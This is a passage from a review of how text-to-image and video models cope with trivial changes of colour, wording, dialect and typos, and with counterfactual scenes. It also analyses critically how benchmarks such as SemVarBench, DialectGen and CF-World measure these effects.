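The researchers selected puzzles that people can solve and checked their difficulty in a human pilot. The scores therefore show a real weakness, especially in the two lower-scoring models, but they can't show brittleness to colour without a matched set of recoloured puzzles. A small test on Raven's matrices in *Video Models Start to Solve Chess, Maze, Sudoku, Mental Rotation* (2025) has the same limitation. In that test, Veo 3.0 did well on sequences of colours and Sora-2 on progressions of shape and number, while Luma Ray-2 failed entirely.

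Experiments with mazes come closer to a controlled change of appearance. *Reasoning via Video* (2025) fine-tuned a video model on mazes with one visual texture and tested it on two others. On three-dimensional mazes, fine-tuning raised the rate of exactly correct solutions by 50 points in one of the unfamiliar textures. *Wan-R1* (2026) compares this kind of fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example solutions, with reinforcement learning, which rewards solutions that a program has checked and found correct. On unseen textures, the model trained by reinforcement learning solved 79.2% of three-dimensional mazes exactly, while the imitation-trained baseline solved 43.1% and 50.0%.

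A video model can learn to solve mazes in a way that still works on new textures, and the training method seems to make a large difference. But reinforcement learning also gave much better results on harder mazes, so its advantage may have little to do with textures and may come from producing a better solver. The brittleness gap also depends on each model's score on the familiar texture, and new textures change more than colour.

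### A replication that nobody seems to have published

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of OpenAI's inverted-puzzle test on a current image generator. None of the eleven subtasks that Liu and colleagues set uses inverted colours. Wiedemer and colleagues tried Veo 3 on four simple sequences inspired by Raven's matrices, but these were not recoloured versions of the same sequence. Veo 3's success rates ranged from 33% to 100% over twelve attempts at each. It failed a harder puzzle that they labelled a visual IQ test.

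The experiment would now be practical. A model must solve a good share of the ordinary puzzles for a drop to be measurable, and the best current generator probably does. Suppose its rubric score of 58% is treated as its success rate on the 326 matrix puzzles, and it solved 48% of their negatives. The standard error of the difference would be about 3.9 percentage points, so the ten-point gap would be unlikely to be due to chance. Comparing each puzzle with its own negative would usually make the estimate more precise.

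A confirmed drop still wouldn't prove that the model lacks the reasoning the puzzle requires. Wiedemer and colleagues note that the same maze can appear as a black-and-white grid, a video game or a photorealistic scene, and they treat a score on any one presentation as a lower bound on what the model can do. A large difference between two presentations is still evidence of brittleness if people find both equally easy. The traffic signs offer some support for that assumption, but matching a sign to a chart is simpler than working out the rule in a matrix, so the replication would also need to have people solve both versions.

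## Controlled tests of rewording the prompt

Several groups have tested rewording directly on text-to-image models, so this section doesn't have to rely on evidence from classifiers. The results are harder to interpret than those of the colour tests, partly because the program that scores the images may also be sensitive to the wording.

### How to build a rewording test

An experimenter writes one or more paraphrases of each prompt and has people confirm that the meaning hasn't changed. The model makes several images from each version, using different seeds, and a person or an automated judge scores them. The experimenter should also compare two batches of images from the same prompt to measure sampling noise, because a difference between versions counts as brittleness only if it is larger than that noise.

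The human check matters because many reworded prompts can fail it. *DialectGen* (Zhou, An and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write prompts in Standard American English, then swapped one word in each for a dialect synonym. Two speakers of the dialect reviewed every pair, and a pair was kept only if both agreed that the prompts meant exactly the same thing and that the dialect version was unambiguous. This removed 35.9% of the prompts.

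The judge should also score both images against the same text. Suppose one prompt says "eggplant" and the other says "brinjal", the Indian English word. A judge that doesn't recognize "brinjal" might give a correct image a low score if it compares each image with the prompt that produced it. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by scoring both images against the "eggplant" prompt. Mañas, Astolfi and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Text-to-Image Consistency via Automatic Prompt Optimization*, likewise score every image against the user's original prompt.

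Even a careful paraphrase can change what a person would draw. If "a cat chasing a mouse" becomes "a mouse being chased by a cat", an illustrator might put the mouse in the foreground, but the cat still does the chasing. A fair judge should ignore that change of emphasis. "A vibrant flower arrangement" describes a different picture from "a flower", so that pair doesn't belong in a test of trivial changes.

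### SemVarBench and the order of words

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Semantic Variation in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, test invariance and sensitivity together. Each item in their benchmark, SemVarBench, has an anchor sentence, a reordering that changes its meaning, and a reordering or slight rephrasing that preserves it. They took templates from 171 Winoground pairs and had GPT-3.5 fill them in. Automated filtering and human review left 11,454 items, and they kept between 600 and 700 difficult ones for testing.

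Take "a mouse chasing a cat" as the anchor, T_a. The version with a different meaning, T_d, is "a cat chasing a mouse", and a version with the same meaning, T_s, could be "a cat being chased by a mouse". The model makes one image from each sentence: I_a, I_d and I_s. A judge then gives a score S(T, I) for how well an image fits a sentence, with up to 0.5 for the right objects and up to 0.5 for the right relations between them. The change in the picture when the meaning changes is

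γ(different) = |S(T_a, I_d) − S(T_a, I_a)| + |S(T_d, I_d) − S(T_d, I_a)|.

Putting T_s and I_s in place of T_d and I_d gives γ(same), the change when only the wording does. The final score, which Zhu and colleagues call SemVarEffect, is

κ = γ(different) − γ(same).

A perfect model draws the mouse chasing the cat for T_a and T_s, and the cat chasing the mouse for T_d. Each picture scores 1 against its own sentence. It scores 0.5 against the reversed sentence because the animals are right but their roles are wrong. So γ(different) is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, γ(same) is 0, and κ is 1.

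A model that drew a cat chasing a mouse whatever the word order would have a κ of 0, because its picture would never change. But its images would score 0.5, 1 and 0.5 against their own sentences, a respectable-looking average of 0.67. An ordinary alignment score can therefore hide a complete failure to use word order.

A model that chose the chaser at random would also get a κ of 0 on average. Any two of its pictures would differ half the time, so both γ values would average 0.5 and cancel. But a model that always reversed the roles would score a perfect 1, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a model can do well on κ while being consistently wrong. κ therefore has to be read together with the average alignment.

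The researchers tested 13 models, using four vision-language models as judges. These are GPT-4o's scores for six of the models tested. Some κ values differ from the subtraction by 0.01 because of rounding.

| Model | Average alignment | γ(different) | γ(same) | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| FLUX.1 dev | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
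| DALL·E 3 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| CogView-3-Plus | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Ideogram 2 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

The low κ values are good evidence that these models made little use of word order on difficult sentences. Colour was the exception, with many models scoring above 0.4, while most other categories stayed below 0.1. When scored by GPT-4 Turbo, Ideogram 2 averaged 0.19 for attribute values such as colour and 0.07 for relations such as chasing.

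Zhu and colleagues also take the high γ(same) values to mean that the models overreact to harmless changes in wording. The data can't support that, because there was only one image per sentence. The random model above would have a γ(same) of 0.5 without reacting to the wording. To measure brittleness, the researchers would need to make two images from the anchor sentence and calculate γ for that pair. If the result were also about 0.3, the wording would have made no difference.

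The size of κ depends on the judge too. Ideogram 2 scored 0.20 with GPT-4o as the judge and 0.09 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Three people rated 80 samples from the four commercial models and found broadly the same trends, but in a closer analysis of CogView-3-Plus, their scores correlated with the automated ones at 0.54 at most. The ordering of the models is therefore more trustworthy than any particular κ value.

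Fine-tuning helped for only some categories. Zhu and colleagues trained the generator of Stable Diffusion XL on well-matched sentences and images from the benchmark's training set. κ rose from 0.08 to 0.18 for colour, which had about 4,400 candidate examples, but fell from 0.05 to 0.01 for direction, which had about 300. Preference training, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse images, could make the model considerably worse. When the researchers applied it to the text encoder for sentences about height, γ(same) rose from 0.23 to 0.53 and κ fell from 0.10 to −0.13, which means the model became more sensitive to word order whether or not the meaning changed.

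They also fine-tuned the model on 80 images of a cat chasing a dog and 80 of the reverse, then tested it on other pairs. For a mouse and a cat, it got only 3 of 30 images right in each direction. For a bull and a man, it got 4 of 30 right in one direction and 5 of 30 in the other. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the underlying problem is understanding relations, not imbalance in the training data. The balanced set was much smaller than the model's original training data, so the test can't rule out the effect of an imbalance there. But a model that simply drew the more familiar scene should have gotten the cat chasing the mouse right, and this one failed at that as often as at the reverse.

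### One dialect word

Changing a single word makes it easier to see what went wrong. Zhou and colleagues compared Standard American English with African American, British, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English, using about 4,200 checked prompts and 17 image and video models. "A squid on a counter" becomes "a sotong on a counter" in Singaporean English, and "brand new sneakers" becomes "brand new kicks" in African American English. They averaged scores over several images per prompt and measured the drop as a percentage of the standard version's score, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.6 counts as 25%.

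Three people rated how well the pictures matched the standard prompt for 5% of the outputs. They didn't need to know the dialects. These are the relative drops in their ratings, in percent, for some of the image models:

| Model | Short prompts | Detailed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 29.8 | 16.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 32.3 | 18.4 |
| FLUX.1 dev | 36.4 | 23.3 |
| DALL·E 2 | 38.6 | 17.7 |
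| DALL·E 3 | 26.6 | 12.2 |
| DALL·E 3 with prompt rewriting | 20.2 | 6.6 |
| GPT Image 1 | 22.2 | 9.0 |

This is some of the best evidence that wording alone can lower a model's performance, because dialect speakers checked the prompts, people rated some of the images and the reference text stayed fixed. The change is trivial for someone who grew up saying "sotong", but many English speakers would have to look the word up. The drop was much smaller for British English, in single figures for most image models, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to its larger share of the training data. This suggests that the models saw too few examples of the dialect words in training, at least for words such as "sotong" that have no other common meaning.

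Errors on words with two meanings were more telling. DALL·E Mini (an open imitation of DALL·E) failed to draw the intended scene for "A man driving his whip", where "whip" is African American English for a car. Zhou and colleagues report that models tend to follow the standard meaning of such words even when the rest of the sentence makes it very unlikely. A learned shortcut would produce this kind of lean towards one familiar answer.

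Every model did better with detailed prompts, and the researchers suggest that the extra context lets a model infer what the unfamiliar word means. A simpler possibility is that the extra details raise the score themselves, since an image for "a large sotong in an aquarium with colorful coral" can get credit for the aquarium and the coral even if the model doesn't know what a sotong is. Scoring only the object that the changed word names would distinguish between the two explanations.

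Zhou and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by training the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 to give a dialect prompt nearly the same vector as its standard equivalent. This raised the average dialect score from 57.8 to 78.0 out of 100, about the same as the 77.9 for standard prompts. But scores on prompts that used the same words in their standard sense fell from 72.8 to 46.3. They then added a penalty for changing the vectors of such prompts and another for changing how ordinary captions relate to a set of reference images. With both penalties, the dialect score was 77.7 and the standard-sense score recovered to 71.2. The generator could evidently already draw the objects before this training. The method requires someone to supply pairs of synonymous prompts.

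Translating the prompts into standard English with GPT-5 raised the dialect score only to 64.6. A perfect translation would have restored the original prompts and closed the 20-point gap, so GPT-5 probably missed or mistranslated many of the words. Some of these prompts may be difficult for any reader who doesn't speak the dialect.

### Typos that a reader would ignore

People read past most spelling mistakes, so typos seem ideal for testing trivial changes. *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks* (2023) covers typing errors, look-alike characters and sound-alike spellings. For example, "A red ball on green grass under a blue sky" becomes "A rde ball on green grass under a blue skky". One of the sound-alike changes is less trivial, because it turns "red" into "read", a real word with another meaning.

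The researchers used a search procedure to find changes that harmed the image. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) also uses captions altered to mislead the model, such as "A big burly griezly bear", and argues that CLIP needs a more robust text encoder. Such attacks show how much harm a small change can do, but not how much an ordinary typing mistake does, since a careless typist isn't searching for the most damaging letter. A test of ordinary mistakes would insert errors at random, at the rate people make them.

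A model should sometimes reproduce a typo exactly, as when a prompt asks for an image containing deliberately misspelled text. *Imag-Eval* (2026) tested such prompts and found that the models' lettering deviated considerably more from the requested text than it did with normal spelling. In 30% of cases, the models made a different spelling mistake from the one requested. Here the models were not sensitive enough to the prompt's exact spelling. Training a model to ignore every misspelling would improve its response to "a rde ball" but make it worse at drawing a deliberately misspelled shop sign.

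### Logically equivalent prompts

The two prompts in each of the 800 pairs in *MetaLogic* are logically equivalent, but not necessarily equally easy to read. The researchers wrote prompts such as "There is a cat and a dog or a dog and a cat" to test "or" with a single correct picture. Longer versions list three objects in several orders, and for these both models sometimes produced pictures containing parts of the prompt as text. A person would probably have to read these prompts more than once.

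An object detector compared one image from each prompt in a pair and flagged a mismatch if the labels, counts or requested positions differed. It flagged 59% of pairs for FLUX.1 dev and 71% for DALL·E 3. The researchers checked ten flagged pairs in each category by hand and agreed with about 90% of the flags. But even when two images really differ, the wording may not be the cause.

For the simplest prompts, which joined objects with "and" and gave no positions, FLUX.1 dev had a mismatch rate of 21%. A model that drew the scene correctly 88% of the time, regardless of word order, would get exactly one of the two images right in 2 × 0.88 × 0.12, or about 21%, of pairs. So a model could produce this rate without being sensitive to wording. The higher rates for complicated prompts show that the models often fail on them, but two images from the same complicated prompt might mismatch about as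 often.

Some of the prompts based on De Morgan's laws can also cause correct images to be counted as errors. One template uses a double negative (it is not the case that there is no cat and no dog), which a picture of a cat, a dog or both would satisfy. A perfect model could draw a cat for one version of the prompt and a dog for the other, and the detector would count an error. *MetaLogic* recognises this difficulty with "or" and tries to avoid it, but the double negatives reintroduce it.

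### When the average stays the same

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Generate Any Scene*, found that paraphrasing made no material difference. Their program assembles scenes from lists of objects, attributes and relations, then uses fixed grammatical rules to turn each scene into a caption. A language model can rephrase the caption, but the researchers skipped this step by default because the rules alone are faster and add fewer invented details.

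Stable average scores and rankings are useful for comparing models, but a model can have both and still be very brittle. Suppose a model succeeds on 60 of 100 captions. After paraphrasing, 20 of those fail and 20 of the others succeed. The average is still 60%, although the outcome changed for 40 captions. Rankings are even less informative, since they stay the same if rewording lowers every model's score by 15 points. Users care about the prompt they typed, so the test has to compare each prompt with its own paraphrases.

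### Searching for a better paraphrase

If wording matters for individual prompts, trying many paraphrases should find some that work better. Mañas and colleagues had a language model write 150 paraphrases of each prompt, without feedback on the resulting images. The text-to-image model made four images from each paraphrase, and an automated scorer checked them against the original prompt.

On captions from MS-COCO, the best paraphrase beat the original by 10% to 11% on a version of CLIPScore and by 10 to 11 percentage points on an automated measure based on yes-or-no questions about the image. On harder prompts from PartiPrompts, the gain was 8% to 10% on the CLIP-based measure and 19 to 22 points on the questions. Mañas and colleagues also tested a method that gives the language model the scores so far and prompts it for improvements, which did slightly better in every setting.

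Luck could account for much of these gains, which makes them weaker evidence of brittleness than they appear. An average over four images is noisy, and the researchers picked the highest of 150 such averages. The largest of 150 draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean. If the scores of single images varied with a standard deviation of 15 points, the four-image averages would have a standard deviation of 7.5, and the winner among 150 equally good prompts would appear to gain almost 20 points. This figure is rough because scores cannot exceed 100 and the images shared random seeds where possible. Testing the winning prompt on fresh images would remove the bias, but the published gains appear to come from the same images used to pick the winner.

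Another comparison in the same paper supports this reading. The researchers made 600 images from each original prompt and 600 from its paraphrases, then kept the highest-scoring ones. The original prompt did better than the random paraphrases, so random rewording offered no advantage over generating more images from the same prompt. The prompts written with feedback beat both, which suggests that some wordings do help, at least by the scorer's standard. Their average gain was under 5% on the question-based measure, much smaller than the best-case figures, and the first round of rewritten prompts was on average worse than the original.

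Many of the successful rewrites also changed more than the wording. Some added detail, as in the flower arrangement, and others moved a neglected object to the front of the sentence. Added detail gives the model new information, so an improvement is weak evidence about the effect of trivial changes. Reordering is a fairer test, but the images for one reordered prompt, which asked for four teacups around a kettle, received a perfect score even though they showed the wrong number of teacups.

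### How much of a caption's style reaches the image

Tao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o caption the same 10,000 pictures, then trained a classifier to tell which model had written a caption. It was right 99.7% of the time. They then used the captions as prompts and trained another classifier to tell from the generated image which model had written the prompt. Of the four image generators tested, FLUX.1 schnell gave the highest accuracy, 49.85%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The same kind of classifier reached 76.7% when sorting natural photographs by the dataset they came from.

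Little of what distinguishes the captions therefore survives in the images. Some of this loss is desirable, because a model should draw the same scene whether a caption begins "the image depicts" or "the overall impression is". But the captions also differ in content. The text classifier still scored over 95% after another model had paraphrased them, and 92.9% on keywords alone. Tao and colleagues found that the images lose real differences in detail, colour, texture and layout, so the low figure partly reflects a failure to respond to what the captions describe.

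When the prompts contained only keywords, the image classifier scored 43.2%, about 10 points above chance, compared with 16.5 points above chance for full captions. More than half of the margin remained after most of the phrasing was removed, which suggests that the choice of things to mention affects the picture more than the style of the sentence does. The experiment is weak evidence of whether the pictures were correct, because two captions can lead to pictures that look alike and are both wrong.

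### Judges that react to the wording

An automated judge also takes text as input, so researchers can test it in the same way as a generator, by keeping the images fixed and changing only the words. *PRSM* (2025) proposes a measure of how similarly CLIP ranks a set of images for a query and for two paraphrases of it, both overall and among the top results. The paper also compares prefixes such as "an image of" and "a picture of", which should make no difference.

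*On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* reports that paraphrasing or shortening sentences changed CLIP's image rankings the most. Changing punctuation or capital letters had smaller effects, but these were still larger than the small shift in the text's vector would suggest. Better training reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

Scoring both images against the same text avoids this problem, but judges have other faults. According to *Re-Thinking the Automatic Evaluation of Image-Text Alignment in Text-to-Image Models* (2025), CLIPScore and a question-based score ranked models differently depending on the random seed, even with 1,000 prompts. Altering an image by a single pixel value changed its CLIPScore by 0.74 on average and by 7.30 in the worst case. VQAScore, which Zhou and colleagues used for most of their results, changed by 0.44 on average. In *Imag-Eval*, a vision-language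 judge rarely agreed with people more than 70% of the time on whether an image was cohesive.

Human ratings are worth collecting, even for a small sample, because an automatic metric can rank models correctly and still badly understate how much their scores drop. Across the models in the dialect test, drops in human ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with drops in VQAScore and 0.92 with drops in CLIPScore. But CLIPScore fell by only about 10%, while human ratings fell by about 30%.

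### Where newer systems stand

OpenAI's models improved steadily in the dialect test. On short prompts, human ratings dropped by 38.6% for DALL·E 2, 26.6% for DALL·E 3 and 22.2% for GPT Image 1. The open models did not improve, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large lost slightly more than Stable Diffusion 1.5. The formula may partly explain this, because a model that draws standard prompts better can have a larger drop when it misses a word.

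GPT Image 1, from 2025, is the newest image generator in these tests of equivalent wording, so they don't measure how well later systems such as Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview handle dialect. GPT Image 1's results also varied widely by dialect around its average. Its VQAScore fell by only 5% on short prompts with a British word, but by 12% with a Singaporean word and about 26% with an African American, Chicano or Indian word.

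## Do failures follow the correlations in the training data?

If a model has learned a shortcut, its failures should depend on what occurred together in its training data. Researchers can't check this from prompts and generated images alone. For a few models the training captions are public, so researchers can count how often a combination occurs in them and compare that with how often the model generates it correctly.

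### Astronauts on horses and horses on astronauts

In *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance*, Lovering and Pavlick (2023) examined this question for Stable Diffusion 2.1. They ran an automatic parser over about 1.3 billion captions from the model's training data and extracted the subject, verb and object wherever the parser found all three. For example, "a dog chasing a ball" yields dog–chase–ball, while "a ball chasing a dog" yields ball–chase–dog. Only about 10% of the captions yielded a relation, since many are fragments such as product names. They selected 769 relations that a person could draw and wrote one prompt for each, beginning "A photograph of". They generated one image per prompt, had five people rate how well it matched the prompt, and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

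They then fitted a regression to estimate the effect of each count while holding the others constant. They used the logarithms of the counts, so each effect below is the change in rating for roughly ten times as many captions.

| Prompts | Average rating | Effect of more captions with the requested relation | Effect of more captions with its reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse never seen in training | 0.56 | +0.31 | – |
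| Requested relation never seen | 0.44 | – | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Both seen, prompt has the commoner order | 0.50 | +0.25 | −0.40 |
| Both seen, prompt has the rarer order | 0.46 | +0.14 | −0.11 (not significant) |

The model did better on relations that appeared more often in its training data. When more than 100 captions contained the requested relation and none contained its reverse, 18 of 26 prompts produced a successful image, meaning one with an average rating above 0.75. Thin coverage and a learned shortcut would both lead to this pattern, so it doesn't help distinguish between them.

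How often the reverse relation appears in the training data is more informative. If Stable Diffusion fails to draw a horse riding an astronaut only because it was trained on too few examples, the number of pictures of astronauts riding horses shouldn't matter. Those pictures might even help, because they show the two together. But if the model has learned to associate "astronaut", "horse" and "riding" with one scene, more pictures of that scene should make it harder for the model to draw a horse riding an astronaut.

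The paper's abstract reports this harm, and a regression on all the prompts together also shows it, with a drop of 0.20. The separate results are much less clear. For relations the model had never seen, where familiarity with the reverse should do the most harm, the drop was only 0.06. Lovering and Pavlick acknowledge later in the paper that they found no strong evidence that the model fails to draw a horse riding an astronaut because it has so often seen an astronaut riding a horse.

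These unseen relations come close to the decisive comparison for a shortcut, because they all have zero training examples but differ in the strength of the competing association. The result is inconclusive, though. A drop of 0.06 with a p-value of 0.38 implies a 95% confidence interval from a drop of about 0.19 to a gain of about 0.07. The true uncertainty is larger, because the regression treats five ratings of one image as independent. The counts are also noisy, which tends to shrink such estimates. Of 100 captions from which the parser had extracted a relation, the researchers judged that 36 should not have yielded one.

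Oddly, the clearest harm fell on prompts with the more common order. The model may assign roles from the words alone, ignoring their order. That would usually produce the right image for the common prompt if the training data showed only astronauts riding horses, but it would fail more often if the data also showed horses riding astronauts. This shortcut should also hurt prompts with the rarer order, however, where the estimated change was −0.11. That estimate becomes −0.14 and borderline significant when the analysis allows for differences between raters, but it is far from significant when each image counts only once. When each image counts once, the reported harm to the more common order is also 0.10 instead of 0.40. This may be a misprint, since averaging equal numbers of ratings should leave the estimate unchanged.

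Lovering and Pavlick tested for the shortcut more directly in a control experiment. If the model draws an astronaut on a horse regardless of which one the prompt says is riding, its image for "horse riding astronaut" should match the opposite description, and the match should improve as that description becomes more common. They had people rate how well the images matched the opposite prompts. For images made from the rarer order, the rating rose by 0.04 for each tenfold increase in the frequency of the more common relation, which is indistinguishable from zero. They say the control results largely match their predictions. Some of the other effects did, but this one doesn't support the idea that the model defaults to the more common scene.

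The average ratings also differ little, at 0.50 for the more common order and 0.46 for the rarer one. Stable Diffusion 2.1 depicted relations poorly in both orders, so a preference for the more common order can explain only a small part of its failures.

A single word's usual role may also matter. Among unseen relations, ratings fell by 0.19 for each tenfold increase in how often the requested subject appears as an object in other captions. A ball is usually chased, so "a ball chasing a dog" puts it in an unfamiliar role, and the model drew two dogs. By the same reasoning, ratings should fall when the requested object usually appears as a subject, but they rose by 0.10, so this explanation fits only part of the data.

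The failed images suggest that rare and common relations may fail for different reasons. In five of six failures with at most three matching captions, either the subject or the object was missing. In six failures on common relations, the subject always appeared and the object appeared in four, but the action was usually wrong and seemed to be replaced by a more common one. Having few training examples would explain the missing subjects and objects, while a learned association would explain the substituted actions. A dozen selected images can't establish this pattern, but larger studies could easily check for it.

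The experiment covers one model with one image per prompt. Lovering and Pavlick write in a later note on the project's web page that reinforcement learning with direct feedback has apparently helped newer models with this kind of problem, although nobody seems to have found a systematic fix.

### Scenes that break natural laws

Outsiders can't repeat the count for the leading commercial models without the training captions, but they can write prompts that contradict what nearly every photograph shows. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (Lei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CF-World, a benchmark of such prompts. The title refers to Bertrand Russell's turkey, which learns to expect food when the farmer arrives, until the farmer kills it on Thanksgiving.

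CF-World has 1,092 scenarios from physics, biology, chemistry, geography and sociology, based on laws that pupils learn in middle school. The language model Gemini 3 Pro drafted 3,000 scenarios, and the researchers kept those that at least two reviewers approved. Each scenario has three prompts. A factual prompt might describe a person wading in a swimming pool. The explicit counterfactual prompt gives both an altered law, that water has infinitely strong surface tension, and its consequence, a person walking on the water. The implicit counterfactual prompt gives only the altered law, so the model has to infer the consequence.

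Two vision-language models, Qwen3-VL and Gemini 3 Pro, scored the images from 0 to 1. All 14 image generators did worse on explicit counterfactual prompts than on factual ones, and worse still on implicit counterfactual ones. The scores for six of the generators are below. Nano Banana Pro is Google's name for Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview.

| Model | Factual, Qwen3-VL | Explicit, Qwen3-VL | Implicit, Qwen3-VL | Factual, Gemini | Explicit, Gemini | Implicit, Gemini |
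|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| BAGEL-CoT | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| FLUX.2 dev | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

The explicit prompts matter most here because they describe the required picture and leave little to deduce. Chance can't explain the drop, because the standard deviation of the explicit scores was at most 0.023 when the researchers repeated the test on the ten open models with five seeds.

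The scoring makes the drop look larger than it is. If a model scores below 0.5 on a factual prompt, Lei and colleagues set its scores for both counterfactual versions to zero. They want to avoid crediting a model for a strange scene when it can't draw the ordinary one, but the rule can only lower the counterfactual scores.

The published averages limit how much difference this rule can make. Qwen-Image averaged 0.83 on factual prompts, so at most 34% of its factual images could have scored below 0.5, even if all the others scored 1. If the scenarios for those images would have scored as well as the others on the explicit prompts, its average there would rise from 0.35 to 0.35 / 0.66, or about 0.53. For Nano Banana Pro, the share is at most 10%, and the average would rise from 0.67 to 0.74. Both models would still do clearly worse on the counterfactual prompts than on the factual ones. But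 the rule can lower weak models' scores more, so it may exaggerate the difference between them and the best models.

The instructions to the judges are another problem. Lei and colleagues told Qwen3-VL to be objective and balanced with factual images, but to look for flaws and score harshly with counterfactual ones, because in early tests it had given high scores to images that looked ordinary. They gave Gemini milder instructions for counterfactual images, telling it to accept minor flaws. The choice of judge matters a good deal for the best models: Nano Banana Pro's drop was 0.28 with Qwen3-VL and 0.17 with Gemini. It matters less for Qwen-Image, whose drops were 0.48 and 0.42. Two people rated 1,000 of the images, and overall their scores agreed slightly better with Qwen3-VL's, so its harsher scores aren't necessarily less accurate.

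Lei and colleagues attribute the drop to "prior lock-in", meaning that the better a model has learned how things normally look, the worse it does on exceptions. Their main evidence is that Qwen-Image scored higher than FLUX.2 dev on factual prompts but lower on explicit counterfactual ones, a result that held across five seeds. But in most of the other results, models that did better on ordinary scenes also did better on impossible ones. With Qwen3-VL as the judge, BAGEL-CoT had the highest factual and explicit scores of the ten open models, and all four commercial models beat it on both.

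### Altered rules, rare pairs and familiar nouns

A model can fail on a prompt about altered surface tension because it can't apply a rule, because it can't combine unusual things, or because a word in the prompt leads it to produce the usual picture. Lei and colleagues tested each possibility on the ten open models.

To test rules, Lei and colleagues wrote 198 prompts about abstract symbols, some following real laws and others changing them, for example by making gravity point to the left. The models scored only 0.19 to 0.61 even under the real laws, and changing the laws usually lowered the scores only a little further. FLUX.2 dev went from 0.53 to 0.52, while Qwen-Image stayed at 0.40. In their introduction, they call this a universal drop, and they later write that rule scores collapse to 0.37 of their factual value. That figure comes from Janus-Pro-7B alone, and the other nine models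 kept at least three quarters of theirs. Most of these failures can therefore be explained without a misleading association, because the models can't reliably follow the ordinary rules either.

To test unusual combinations, the researchers took 113 rare pairs of concepts from earlier work and had Gemini 3 Pro supply a common counterpart for each. The models scored between 0.92 and 0.99 on the common pairs and between 0.80 and 0.90 on the rare ones, with each model dropping by 0.07 to 0.15. This comparison is fairer than the main benchmark because the judge had the same instructions for both kinds of pair. However, the same drop would be expected if the training data simply contained too few examples of the rare pairs.

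The high scores for rare pairs also suggest that models can often handle unusual combinations. Even Stable Diffusion 2.1 could draw a red dog and a blue dog in Lovering and Pavlick's tests, although it drew an astronaut riding a horse when they asked for a horse riding an astronaut. These are single examples, but they fit the word-order benchmarks, where models did better on colours than on relations.

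Lei and colleagues tested whether familiar nouns cause the failures by rewriting the explicit counterfactual prompts. They replaced the nouns for the target object or attribute with descriptions and left the altered law unchanged. This is like asking for "a long curved fruit" instead of "a banana". If the noun itself triggers the usual image, a description should weaken the association. Scores rose for all ten models, by 0.01 to 0.09.

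The average gain was about 0.04, or roughly 8% of the average gap between the factual and explicit scores. For several models, the gain was no larger than the variation between seeds. Ten gains out of ten would be very unlikely by chance, so the effect is probably real. However, a description may also help by spelling out details that the noun leaves implicit. Describing an unrelated noun in the same prompt would be a useful control.

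Lei and colleagues interpret this test differently in their introduction and their results, and the numbers support the interpretation in the results. In the introduction, they call the improvements notable and conclude that the models rely heavily on shortcuts between text and images. In the results, they call the improvements generally modest and conclude that associations with particular words are not the main source of the failures.

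This test offers little support for the researchers' further suggestion that diffusion models tie their associations to particular words, while unified models, which handle text and images together, hold them at a deeper level that rewording can't change. The average gain was 0.045 for the four diffusion models and 0.032 for the six unified ones, and without FLUX.2 dev the diffusion average would fall to 0.03.

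### How the newest models do

Newer systems still fail on many counterfactual prompts. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) contains 801 deliberately difficult prompts in nine categories. The prompts in one category contradict common knowledge, such as a football team celebrating because it got the lowest score. Under the strict score, an image passes only if it meets every requirement. In this category, 27.8% of Nano Banana Pro's images passed, compared with 23.0% for OpenAI's newer GPT-Image-2.5.

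GenOlympiad has no matched factual prompts, so we can't tell how much of the difficulty with scenes that defy expectations comes from contradicting common knowledge. Results in the other categories suggest that this is not the main obstacle. On prompts that require a picture to agree with world knowledge, such as showing the right national flags, Nano Banana Pro passed only 10.5% of the time and GPT-Image-2.5 only 6.8%. However, the prompts in the two categories may differ in difficulty for many other reasons.

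Hu and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra, a language model that drew its pictures by writing web page code. It passed 38.4% of the counterfactual prompts. Its failures are very unlikely to come from reproducing familiar photographs, because the code specifies the picture explicitly. Some of these prompts must be hard for other reasons, though drawing with code has its own difficulties.

GPT-Image-2.5's pass rate on counterfactual prompts rose from 23.0% to 33.0% when the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts first. Rewriting with another model, PromptEnhancer, produced no gain. GPT-Image-2.5 could evidently draw some of the scenes that it had failed to draw from the original wording. GPT-5.6 Sol may have done some of the reasoning as well as changing the words, much as an explicit CF-World prompt includes reasoning that an implicit one leaves to the image model.

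### Changing the prompt while the image forms

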